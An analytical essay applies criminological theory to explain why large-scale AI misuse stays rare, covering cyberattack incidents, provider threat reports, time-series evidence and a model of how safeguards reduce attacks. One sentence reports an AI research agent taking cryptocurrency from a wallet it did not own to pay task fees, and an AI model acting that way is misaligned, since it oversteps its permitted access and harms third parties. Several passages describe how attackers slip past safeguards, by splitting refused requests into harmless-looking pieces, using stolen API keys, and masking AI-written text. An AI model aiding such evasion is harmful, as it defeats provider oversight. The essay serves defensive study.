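# Why large-scale AI misuse is rare: separating capability, opportunity and safeguards

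## How criminology explains crimes that do not happen

AI misuse is the intentional use of an AI model to cause harm, including breaking into computers, running frauds, working towards weapons and abusing others. It excludes accidents and harm that a model causes by acting on its own. Misuse is large-scale when it causes mass casualties or as much harm as the worst incidents of its kind from before AI. More than a billion people now use AI, some of whom surely wish others harm, and the best models are highly capable at technical work. Yet investigators have traced few catastrophes to misuse, and it is not obvious why.

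Where a model runs may partly explain why large-scale misuse is rare. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, where the provider can see what users ask and refuse to help. Safeguards are a provider's measures against misuse: refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones), identity checks and account bans. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it out of its developer's sight. The developer can train the model to refuse requests, but cannot see who is asking or close anyone's account.

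Crimes fail to happen for many reasons that have little to do with any one tool. Criminology therefore suggests looking beyond the two obvious explanations for the rarity of large-scale AI misuse, that safeguards work or that models are less useful to criminals than people feared. Most criminologists have asked why some people are more inclined to crime than others, but in the early 1970s a few researchers at the British Home Office began asking about the situations in which people offend. Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*, recalls that the first reviewer of their work predicted "it won't catch on", but it did. Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, made the stronger claim that opportunity is itself a cause of crime, since nobody can commit a crime without the physical means and the opening to do it, however much they want to.

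### An offender, a target and nobody in the way

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson's routine activity theory, published in 1979, holds that a predatory crime, such as a burglary or a robbery, needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian at the same place and time. A guardian is any person or system whose presence makes an attack harder. Police officers seldom fill this role. According to Felson and Clarke, a neighbour, a doorman or a co-worker usually does, just by being around and often without meaning to. A target can be a person or an object, and its appeal depends on its value to the offender, its weight, its visibility and how easily the offender can get to it.

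Conditions such as where a car is parked can greatly affect the risk of crime. Using the British Crime Survey, Clarke and his colleague Pat Mayhew found that, over the same length of time, a car's risk of theft was 11 times as high in a public car park as in its owner's driveway, and 225 times as high as in its owner's garage. A gap that large is hard to explain by the character of thieves.

Cohen and Felson built the theory to explain why American crime rose through the 1950s and 1960s while incomes and education rose and poverty fell, the opposite of what theories about deprivation would predict. Simply Psychology's *Routine Activities Theory*, a reference article, summarises their test. It used about three decades of national data on the spread of small, valuable goods and on a "household activity ratio", a stand-in for how many homes stood empty during the day. Predatory crime rose with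 the ratio. More women had taken paid work and more people commuted, leaving homes empty, and those homes now contained portable televisions. Felson and Clarke report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television set on sale that year.

None of this required criminals to become more numerous or more determined. However, national trends can move together without one causing the other, and the 1979 data do not link individual burglaries to empty houses. A 1981 study by Cohen and two colleagues used survey data on individuals and found that exposure, nearness to offenders and weak guardianship accounted for much of the link between social position and the risk of becoming a victim. This strengthens the evidence, but it is still a correlation.

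If crime can rise with no change in the number of willing offenders, it can also stay low when there are many of them. The rarity of AI catastrophes therefore does not show that few people want to misuse AI.

### Effort, risk and the steps of a crime

Routine activity theory takes the offender's motive as given and explains little about how offenders think. The rational choice perspective fills this gap by proposing that offenders want something from a crime and weigh the effort, risk and reward, if only briefly. *The Reasoning Criminal* (Cornish and Clarke, 1986) collected the early work on this perspective in conference papers on how shoplifters, robbers and burglars make decisions. Offenders are rational only in a limited sense, because they have little time and poor information and attend mostly to their immediate situation. The chance that someone will stop them on the spot matters more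 to them than a distant prison sentence.

German motorcycle thefts show how much a small obstacle can affect an offender's decision. From 1980 the authorities progressively enforced a law requiring riders to wear helmets. Many motorcycle thefts are unplanned, and a thief who had not brought a helmet would stand out at once. Thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986, according to the figures Clarke reproduces. Car thefts were about 6,000 higher at the end of the period than at the start, and bicycle thefts were lower. Thieves could have carried helmets, but most were evidently not determined enough to do so. Criminologists call it deterrence when an offender decides not to try because the expected risk or effort is too high, and the helmet law raised both a little.

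One objection from within the field is the psychologist Richard Wortley's argument that situations can create the motive for a crime as well as the opportunity. They can prompt, pressure, permit or provoke someone who had no intention of offending. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, conceded part of this. They described the assumption that offenders are already motivated as a simplification that is good enough for practical prevention, and argued that Wortley's triggers matter mainly for particular settings and crimes. Their simplification seems reasonable for planned, large-scale harm, but less so for a teenager who makes an abusive image of a classmate because an app offers to do it.

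Deciding to offend is also only the start of a crime. Cornish's *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* studies crimes as scripts, each an ordered series of scenes. Cornish took the idea from cognitive scientists, whose favourite example was a restaurant visit, in which a customer enters, waits for a table, orders, eats, pays and leaves. In a crime, the offender prepares, enters the setting, waits for the right conditions or creates them, takes the steps that lead up to the act, commits it, deals with the aftermath and gets away. After taking a car, professional thieves must still hide it, disguise it, find a buyer and hand it over, so someone who can start any car but has nobody to sell it to cannot work as a professional car thief.

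Every scene can go wrong, and Cornish listed ways a script could break down so that planners could see where to intervene. How much a new tool helps an offender depends on how likely the offender was to fail at the scene it improves. Suppose a crime has five scenes and the offender has an 80% chance of completing each, independently of the rest. The crime succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A tool that makes one scene certain to succeed raises that to 41%, a modest gain. Now suppose the offender has only a 2% chance of completing one scene and an 80% chance of completing each of the other four. The crime succeeds less than 1% of the time, and a tool that raises the 2% to 80% makes success forty times as likely.

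Real steps are not independent, and people try again after failing. Cornish points out that offenders work in a hostile environment, so experienced ones develop alternatives for when a scene fails, while beginners have few. In *Rewriting the Script*, Ekblom and Gill (2015) argue that the script concept's foundation in cognitive science is unclear and too narrow for how researchers now use it. They set out to broaden it, but their criticism does not undermine the practice of listing the steps.

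### What offenders bring with them

In *Going equipped. Criminology, situational crime prevention and the resourceful offender*, Ekblom and Tilley (2000) wrote that researchers in their own field, situational crime prevention, had neglected offenders' resources. They argued that people can exploit a potential opportunity only if they have the resources to do so. Understanding patterns of crime therefore requires asking what resources a crime needs, who has them, and how social and technical change spreads them.

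An AI model is a resource that can supply knowledge, labour or fluent writing to someone who lacked them. The useful measure of its effect is uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the best other tools available. A skilled programmer and a novice can get very different uplift from the same system, as in the arithmetic above.

Handguns are the standard example of a resource that changes how much harm people do. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 9*, part of a guide to crime prevention, compares the United States with England and Wales in 1980–84. The American homicide rate was 8.5 times as high, and the rate of homicide with handguns was 75 times as high. Countries differ in many ways, so a comparison of two similar cities is more persuasive. Seattle and Vancouver had similar rates of assault and of killings without guns in 1980–86, but the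 risk of being murdered with a handgun was five times as high in Seattle, where handguns were easier to get.

### The British gas suicides

If a tool can add harm, removing one should reduce harm, unless people switch to another. The classic evidence is Clarke and Mayhew's 1988 study of suicide. Although suicide is not a crime, it is a hard test for any theory about convenience because most people think of it as deeply motivated.

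In 1958 domestic gas accounted for half of all suicides in England and Wales. The gas was made from coal and contained a lot of carbon monoxide. During the 1960s suppliers switched to gas made from oil, which contained less carbon monoxide, and then to natural gas from the North Sea, which contained none. They switched to save money, so the timing was unrelated to any campaign against suicide, and the result is close to a natural experiment. These are the figures for selected years from the table in Clarke, with deaths by other methods calculated by subtraction.

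| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1968 | 4,584 | 988 | 3,596 |
| 1971 | 3,945 | 346 | 3,599 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

Clarke puts the overall fall in suicides at 35% between 1958 and 1977, but his table shows 26% for those years; 35% is the drop from the 1963 peak to the 1975 low. Either fall is large, and it came during a period of economic trouble when suicide was generally rising elsewhere in Europe. *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides declined in every age and sex group, in step with the carbon monoxide content of domestic gas.

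The last column complicates the simple version of the story. Deaths by other methods rose by 1,275 over the whole period, about half the number by which gas deaths fell. Kreitman noticed the increase too, and found it marked in some groups. Some of it may have been displacement, the term for a blocked person's move to another tool, target or method. But more than half of the rise had happened by 1963, when gas deaths had barely begun to drop. Over the next twelve years, gas deaths fell by 2,345 and other suicides rose by only 324. Unemployment is another possible explanation. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that it correlated with non-gas suicides at +0.88 between 1955 and 1980. Two series that both climb for decades will often correlate strongly whatever the cause, so this does not rule out switching, but it does mean that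 the rise could have another cause.

The evidence still supports the limited but important claim that many people who would have killed themselves with gas did not go on to die by another method. Felson and Clarke attribute this to the drawbacks of the alternatives. Gas was already in most homes, while other methods required more preparation or resolve, or things that not every household had. Later reviews of crime prevention have likewise found that displacement, where it occurs at all, is partial.

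The finding applies to AI only if the alternatives are noticeably worse for the person who would use them. Where another model or an ordinary web search does nearly as well, blocking one model is like closing one of several gas taps. Felson and Clarke argue that if removing opportunities reduces crime, adding them must increase it. A convenient new means of doing harm could therefore increase harm even if no one's motives changed.

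### Where an AI model fits

In these terms the person is the offender and the model is a tool. Dzuba (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in social engineering*, a review of AI-aided deception, asks whether an automated system that picks and deceives victims might itself count as the motivated offender. Tong (2025), in *The New Actor*, also considers AI as a potential agent but concludes that existing frameworks still apply, because AI-aided crime still starts with human intent and people take the profits and bear the legal consequences. Tong's answer is right for misuse, which is intentional by definition and is a different problem from a system that offends on its own account.

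The provider of a hosted model is an unusual kind of guardian. Most guardians, such as a neighbour or a bank's fraud check, are close to the target. The provider is close to the tool instead, and can see the offender making preparations that the victim will never see. Later versions of the theory have a closer term, "place manager", for someone who controls a setting as a shopkeeper controls a shop. An open-weight model lacks that guardian, but the guardians around the target remain.

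Opportunity covers all the other conditions, outside the model, that make an attack possible and worthwhile: an able attacker, a reachable target, weak protection and suitable tools. These tools include substitutes, which do the same job for the attacker without an AI model. Each familiar explanation for the rarity of large-scale misuse points to a different factor. The model may add too little as a resource, or few able people may want to mount such attacks and their targets may be well protected. Attackers may already have substitutes that work well enough, or the provider may stop them. These explanations can all be true together, and in different proportions for fraud and for biological weapons. Felson and Clarke insist that opportunities are so specific to each offence that stealing a car for a joyride and stealing one for its parts need separate analysis.

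Dzuba applies the three original elements to AI-aided deception and finds that all of them have shifted in attackers' favor. Models lower the skill an attacker needs, widen the search for victims and help messages get past filters. The paper relies largely on other reviews, news articles and security companies' reports, so it is better evidence of how AI could shift each element than of how much it has.

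Steinmetz (2025), in *Routine Activities Theory?*, doubts that routine activity theory is a causal theory at all. The original account is vague about which social changes matter, which routines they alter, and how the change produces crime. Parts of it also risk being true by definition. If a guardian counts as capable only when no crime occurs, then the claim that a crime happened because there was no capable guardian can never be wrong. And if what matters is whether the offender perceives a guardian, the theory cannot be distinguished from rational choice or deterrence theory. Felson (2025), in *Twelve Tests for Tautology, Applied to the Routine Activity Approach*, answered two papers that had called the theory circular. He put the 1979 text through twelve tests and reported that it passed them all. However, Felson is one of the theory's two inventors, and showing that the theory is not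 circular would not settle the complaint about vagueness.

Steinmetz still thinks the scheme is extraordinarily useful for description, but suggests going back to calling it an "approach". Felson and Clarke had used that word in 1998 because too many loose ends remained to call it a "theory". Treating it as an approach makes sense for AI too, where circularity is a risk because it is easy to conclude from a year without a catastrophe that the safeguards must have been capable. Measuring each element separately from the outcome avoids this. Testers can find out whether novices complete a task with a model's help, and whether a safeguard stops people who are trying to get around it, without first knowing how many attacks took place.

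### When offender and target need not meet

Cohen and Felson wrote about burglars who had to be at the house. Online, as Simply Psychology notes, there is effectively no distance between offender and target, and data have no weight to make them hard to steal, as a television does. A fraudster can send a message to thousands of people, including some in other countries who may not read it until days later. Having to be in the same place as the target at the same time limits how many houses one burglar can visit, whereas an online offender needs only a connection to reach a target.

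Some parts of the theory apply to cybercrime better than others. Rutger Leukfeldt and Majid Yar tested them in 2016 on a survey of 9,161 people and six types of cybercrime, a study that Simply Psychology summarises. People who were more visible online were more often victims, as they are offline. Accessibility and a person's own caution mattered for only some of the crimes. The value of the target and protective software made almost no difference. One possible reason is that many online offenders attack indiscriminately. A survey of individuals provides little evidence about the defences of a bank or a power company, so the result does not show that technical protection is useless. But it is a reason not to assume that a guardian works just because it is installed.

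Distance matters less for some harms than for others. A phishing campaign can run entirely on a network, and a model can help with nearly every step. Someone who wants to release a pathogen still has to obtain materials, work with them by hand and carry the result to where people are. For those steps, weight, place and the presence of other people matter as much as they did when routine activity theory was published in 1979.

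## How much AI misuse has been seen, and how much goes unseen

People who call AI misuse rare may mean that it is a small share of all AI use, that there have been few incidents, or that few incidents have done great harm. As of late 2026, nobody has a good measure of the share, and the number of incidents is already large, but it still looks true that few have done great harm.

### A small share of a very large number

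Misuse is probably a small share of AI use, but if one in 100,000 of AI's billion-plus users misused it, there would be over 10,000 misusers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) has the closest thing to a public ratio of misuse to legitimate use. It estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. That is mildly reassuring, but it also means that running scams is at least a third as common a use of ChatGPT as identifying them.

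Even someone with every log would struggle to calculate the share. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website, which may be innocent or criminal depending on what the person does next. In one case, the model refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious code. The developer then asked for harmless-looking pieces and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI banned the developer's accounts, but it is unclear how many of those requests for pieces should count as misuse.

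### Hundreds of reported attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public ledger of cyberattacks in which the attackers reportedly used AI, lists 289 since January 2023: 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. It grades 146 as confirmed, meaning that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator had evidence that the attackers used AI and said so.

Some of the growth in entries reflects an increase in published reports. Eight of the 27 entries for 2024 are hacking groups that used ChatGPT, and five of those date from February, when OpenAI began publishing threat reports. But the ledger also counts each operation as one incident, however many victims it had. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, starting on 25 September 2026.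 Fees for the DeepSeek and Anthropic models came to about $5,000. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, so the operation could be counted as one incident or about 100.

Security companies called the following month "Black October". Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026) collects conflicting figures. In a Reuters survey of 16 companies, including insurers and firms that help victims of hacking, several reported two to five times their usual number of cases. The security company Rapid7 saw 41% more incidents, but most were minor, and the number of serious breaches stayed about the same. Two other security companies, Sophos and Huntress, saw no change.

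These are counts of all attacks, with or without AI, and some of the month's best-known incidents were not misuse. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, attributes some of them to human error and others to models doing things that nobody had asked for. An OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency from a wallet it did not own to pay the fees for a coding task. Percentages in headlines can be just as hard to interpret. In CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, "linked" could mean anything from a translated ransom note to an agent that ran the whole break-in.

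The ledger's confirmed cases alone include well over a hundred attacks, some with many victims, so the number of incidents does not need explaining.

### How much harm counts as large-scale

Misuse counts as large-scale if it matches the worst incidents of its kind from before AI, so each kind of harm needs its own benchmark. For destructive cyberattacks, the obvious benchmark is NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017 and did roughly $10 billion in damage. For breaches of personal data, it might be the 2013 attack on Yahoo, which the company later said had affected all three billion of its accounts. The misuse of AI must also have caused the harm. A cyberattack that did $10 billion in damage would not count if the attackers had used a chatbot only to correct their spelling.

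Judging incidents one at a time works poorly for fraud, because its harm is the sum of many small thefts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to get Indonesian men to pay for fake dating services. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. At $5,000 a day each, about 5,500 such operations would steal $10 billion in a year. AI could therefore make fraud much worse without any single case meeting the definition.

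#### The ShinyHunters breaches

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes several groups that used Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it unless the victim pays. The groups took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records.

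Other victims were software companies through which the attackers could reach customers' data. One breach exposed about 200 customer organisations and another exposed thousands. In one operation, the attackers used AI agents for nearly all of the work and copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours.

This is plainly misuse, and the model did much more than correct spelling. But on the known facts, it is not large-scale. Tens of millions of records is far fewer than Yahoo's three billion, and an attacker who gets into a system may not take all the records it holds. Anthropic gives no figure for the financial damage from these breaches. To reach NotPetya's total, thousands of customer organisations would have had to lose millions of dollars each, which seems unlikely but possible.

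#### The Binance theft

In the other hard case, the size of the harm is easier to judge but AI's role is harder. On 29 October 2026 attackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking group. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, calls it the biggest hack in crypto history. Other companies froze about $2.5 billion of the money, which left a net loss of roughly $3.8 billion, still more than twice the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers took from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The attack did less damage than NotPetya, but it easily matches the worst thefts of its kind.

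According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), Binance said that a tampered developer download, a fake recruitment process and the company's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of its wallet engineers. Using a victim's own AI in an attack is still misuse, since the definition does not depend on who owns the model.

Nobody has established how much difference AI made to the theft. Global Rift reports that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found "no public evidence" that the attackers used AI tools to break in. It also reports a later claim by Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, that the attackers had used AI to analyse parts of the company's source code, cutting months of work to a day. Zhao may have been in a position to know, but his company had just lost billions, which gave him a reason to make the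 attackers sound formidable, though he did admit that the company could have prevented the theft. Roberts found no evidence that AI agents had carried out the attack directly, but inferred from its speed that the hackers were at least using AI to improve their methods.

Tricking employees and stealing their access are old methods, and Global Rift notes that North Korean hackers used similar ones against Bybit. If the attackers could have reached the wallets another way, the AI saved them time but the theft would have happened anyway. If the internal tool gave them access they couldn't otherwise have got, the theft is large-scale misuse. It is best treated as a possible case until investigators publish more. Even if it were counted, there would still be few incidents of great harm.

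### Who is counting, and what they can see

Model providers have the closest view of attackers because they can read what attackers type. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks that broke its rules. Its reports describe attackers' methods well. Since June 2025, for example, they have described scams in three stages: making contact, stirring up emotion and extracting money.

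AI companies see much less of the results of misuse than of the requests, because the results happen on other companies' platforms. In an influence operation that OpenAI named "Fish Food", some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seems to have mattered more than the text. Someone who saw only the requests to ChatGPT could not have told which posts were widely viewed.

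Anthropic describes misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs). It chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". They are good evidence of how serious misuse had become, but not of how common it was.

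This difference in selection makes the two companies' findings hard to compare. In October 2025 OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive capabilities. Less than a year later Anthropic wrote that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it described. Models improved a great deal in between, but readers cannot tell how much of the contrast reflects that improvement and how much reflects Anthropic's preference for striking cases.

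Google and Microsoft offer AI models and also run email and cloud services that attackers target, so they can see both attackers' requests for AI help and the attacks themselves. *Google Warns of Faster AI Cyberattacks* (Kinchlow, 2026) reports that Google has found attackers using AI agents to automate parts of their attacks. In July 2026, Microsoft described a way to steal data and deliver malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic later described Russian-speaking spies who had used Claude throughout their operations and had attacked hotel guests this way. Two companies' accounts are much more convincing together than either is alone when one company has seen the tools being built and the other has seen the attack.

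Police figures rely on reports from victims. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, for example, collects reports of losses that a model provider would never hear about. But victims of fraud usually know how much money they lost, not whether a model wrote the messages that persuaded them, so a figure for AI-related fraud based on complaints depends partly on their guesses. Complaints and provider reports can still support each other. OpenAI banned accounts behind a scam whose operators posed as lawyers and as the FBI's complaint centre, and offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to fraud. OpenAI could not verify how much the operators had taken, but the FBI had warned the public about the same scam.

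The incident ledger *AI Hacking Incidents* is only as reliable as its sources. Of its 289 entries, 57 are backed by two or more independent publishers. Most of the others rely on a single company or newspaper.

### Did cybercrime jump when ChatGPT came out?

Another approach is to test whether cybercrime as a whole rose once AI tools were available. This could pick up attacks in which nobody noticed the AI. Luu and Samuel (2025) tried this in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, using an interrupted time series. They fitted a trend to data from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and tested whether the level or the trend changed afterwards.

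They used two sets of data. One was 464,190,074 reports of malicious internet addresses made to the website AbuseIPDB between January 2022 and October 2023. The other was 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams made to the website Chainabuse between January 2021 and October 2023. For each they fitted this equation to the weekly counts:

reports in a week = β₀ + β₁ × (weeks since the start) + β₂ × (0 before the release, 1 after it) + β₃ × (weeks since the release) + error

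β₁ is the trend before ChatGPT, β₂ is the immediate jump at its release, and β₃ is the change in the trend after that. Luu and Samuel repeated the analysis with a second model that allows for each week's count tending to resemble the previous week's. For the scams, this model also adjusted for the price of Bitcoin. In the table, p is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if nothing had changed.

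| Weekly reports | Estimate | Main model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious addresses | Immediate jump | +1,120,000 (p < 0.001) | +1,120,000 (p < 0.001) |
| Malicious addresses | Change in trend | −16,670 (p = 0.079) | −16,670 (p = 0.404) |
| Crypto scams | Immediate jump | +722 (p < 0.001) | +700 (p = 0.033) |
| Crypto scams | Change in trend | +10.2 (p = 0.044) | +13.6 (p = 0.263) |

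Reports of malicious addresses jumped by about a quarter, and reports of scams by about three quarters, compared with the main model's estimate for the week of the release. Both jumps also appear in the second model, but the changes in trend do not, so there is little support for the paper's further finding of a sustained rise in crypto scams.

Anything else that changed around the end of November 2022 could produce the same result. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that month, for example, leaving many anxious customers for scammers to approach, and adjusting for the price of Bitcoin would not fully capture that. Reports to AbuseIPDB can also rise because more organisations connect their security systems to it, even if attacks do not increase. Researchers usually address this problem with a control series, which tracks something exposed to the same events but not to the new technology.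 Luu and Samuel did not use a control, which they say would strengthen the method, and they warn readers to be cautious about cause and effect.

The timing is also odd. Criminals had to hear about ChatGPT, try it and work out what it was good for, so we would expect its effect to start small and grow. Instead, the estimates show a sudden jump with no clear growth afterward. The study is good evidence that reports rose around the time of ChatGPT's release, but weak evidence that AI caused the rise. Its data also end in October 2023, long before AI agents could carry out much of an attack.

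### The dark figure

Criminologists call offences that never enter the records the dark figure. For burglary and car theft, they estimate it with surveys such as the British Crime Survey, which asks people about crimes whether or not they told the police. These surveys work because people know when their car has been stolen, but they would work badly for AI misuse because victims often cannot tell that the attacker used a model. Researchers can instead examine how offences drop out of the record and which way each gap distorts it.

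Each provider sees only its own platform, so some misuse goes uncounted. OpenAI banned a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. If the user had written those reports alone, OpenAI would have known only about the refused request.

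Adding up the companies' totals can also overcount misuse slightly, because two providers can each report the same people. OpenAI, for example, recognised the actor behind an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed as one it had already banned.

Attackers also try to avoid detection, and the competent ones presumably do it better. One scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many readers had come to see as a sign of AI writing. Others use stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software connect to a model. Anthropic points out that the attacker's activity then looks like the customer's. It describes one politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

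Misusers who hide successfully are missing from the count, and because the careless ones tend to get caught, misusers as a group look less skilled than they are. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate built an elaborate system for harvesting passwords but left a server's address exposed. Any study of accounts that a provider has caught, including the study of 832 banned accounts discussed later, uses a sample skewed toward careless users.

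Open-weight models create a bigger gap because their developers have no logs of their use. This lowers the count of known misuse and makes hosted models seem to account for a larger share than they do. Investigators can still find traces on a victim's network or the attacker's servers, and researchers learn something from what members of criminal forums choose to discuss. But *AI Hacking Incidents* names the model in only 119 of its 289 cases, so for most known attacks the public record doesn't show whether the model was open-weight or hosted.

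Security companies also have a motive to find AI wherever it might plausibly be, because they sell protection and a frightening new kind of attacker is good for sales. This pushes up both the count and AI's apparent role. The risk is greatest where the evidence is indirect, as in another 110 of the ledger's entries, where a security firm or agency inferred AI use from signs such as the style of the code. The same motive makes the reports from Sophos and Huntress of no change in October more believable, since a surge would have been better for business.

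AI providers have mixed motives for reporting misuse. Publishing a case shows that the company is vigilant, and perhaps that its models are powerful. This favours dramatic cases, which make the average case look worse than it is. A case that the company missed for months is embarrassing and may never be published, which lowers the count. OpenAI's conclusion that its models gave hackers nothing new also suited OpenAI, though that does not make it wrong. Victims mostly prefer not to talk about attacks. Canada's government confirmed in November 2026 that intruders apparently using AI had got into several departments' networks, but as Global Rift notes, it did not say who the intruders were or what they had taken.

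The true number of incidents seems to be higher than the recorded number, probably by a lot, because most of these gaps hide cases, and the ones that inflate the count mainly affect how AI's role is described. The average unrecorded case is probably also less serious than the published ones, since the largest harms are the least likely to go entirely unrecorded. Nobody could have overlooked $6.3 billion leaving Binance, for example. But the attackers destroyed log records that held clues to how they broke in, and evidence of AI's part in a disaster can disappear in the same way.

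Espionage is the main exception, because spies succeed when nobody notices. The Russian-speaking group that Anthropic caught had taken more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government authority and spent several days reverse-engineering stolen software from a military drone's vision system. A more careful group could do the same or worse with an open-weight model, and its victims might not find out for years.

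## Why a low count cannot by itself show its cause

If great harm from AI misuse is still rare, the count alone cannot reveal which explanation is right. A simple formula makes the difficulty easier to see:

successful AI-assisted attacks per year = N × c × m × g × s

N is the number of people with a motive for a particular kind of attack, and the formula assumes each would try once a year. Of these people, c is the share competent to carry out the attack with the tools at hand, including AI, and m is the share of competent people who choose to use a model. The last two terms are g, the chance that safeguards let the needed help through, and s, the chance that the attack then succeeds.

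Each explanation for the rarity of large-scale misuse involves different factors. If models add too little, c and s stay low even among people who have access to them. A shortage of able attackers means a low N or c, and well-guarded targets mean a low s. Good substitutes for AI lower m, because attackers have less reason to use it, and effective safeguards lower g.

### Two worlds with the same count

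The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how different two worlds can be while producing the same count.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated people (N) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who are competent (c) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Share of those who choose a model (m) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that safeguards let the help through (g) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that the attack then succeeds (s) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
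| **Successful attacks per year** | **0.3** | **0.3** |
| Successful attacks per year without safeguards | 3 | 0.3 |

In World A, 200 of the 10,000 motivated people are competent, and 60 of those use a model. Safeguards stop all but six, whose attacks succeed 5% of the time. That makes 0.3 successes a year, or about one every three years. World B has a tenth as many motivated people, and its safeguards stop nobody. Six people again get help, so the count is also 0.3.

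But the right policy differs between the two worlds. Removing the safeguards would lead to ten times as many attacks in World A, while in World B it would only spare legitimate users some needless refusals. A company defending its safeguards and a critic who says they are only for show could both cite the same year with few attacks as evidence.

### Attacks that would have happened anyway

The formula counts attacks that involve AI, but AI does not cause all of them. Suppose the attackers in World A could use older tools instead, and would succeed 3% of the time rather than 5%. Then 0.18 of the 0.3 AI-assisted successes a year would have happened without AI, and AI causes only the other 0.12.

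The same subtraction applies to the safeguards. Without them, 54 more people would get the help they wanted and would carry out 2.7 successful AI-assisted attacks a year. But if those people are already attacking with older tools, they succeed 1.62 times a year anyway, so the safeguards prevent about 1.1 attacks a year. The safeguards would prevent all 2.7 only if everyone they blocked gave up. The British gas suicides raised the same question about whether people who lose access to one method give up.

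Published figures rarely include this subtraction. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. A hacking group that starts using a chatbot can bring all of its attacks into that category, even if it attacks no more often than before. In the formula, m has then risen, though the world may be no more dangerous. CSIS argues that AI's main effect so far is to make existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible. That could mean many extra attacks or mostly the old ones done with less work, and the 89% rise is consistent with either.

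### Dividing the credit

The number of attacks comes from multiplying several factors, so there is no single answer to how much of the reduction is due to safeguards. If World A had no barriers, every motivated person would be competent, use a model, get help and succeed, and there would be 10,000 attacks a year. Safeguards that block 90% of the people who reach them would prevent 9,000 of those attacks if they were added first, but only 2.7 if they were added after all the other barriers.

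One way around this is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses it in nine models of cyberattacks developed mainly at the research organisation SaferAI. The method is applied to logarithms, so a factor's credit depends on how many times larger or smaller it makes the total. In World A, all the barriers together cut attacks from 10,000 to 0.3, a factor of about 33,000. The safeguards cut attacks by a factor of 10, so they get 22% of the credit.

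That settles the order, but we still have to choose a starting point. There is no obvious reason to compare World A with a world where everyone is competent, since most people who would like to build a weapon would fail even if nobody tried to stop them. If we treat competence as fixed at 2%, the safeguards' share rises to 35% even though the safeguards haven't changed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues start from a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI, and they found no factor that drove the increase from that baseline across all nine models. Their baseline is sensible for studying what AI adds, but it is the wrong one for explaining why attacks are rare.

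The problem is worse when each of several barriers would be enough on its own to prevent the misuse, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose a provider refuses every request for help with a certain fraud, and banks block every payment that the fraud would produce. If either barrier were removed, the other would still keep anyone from losing money. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that both were useless, and might then remove both.

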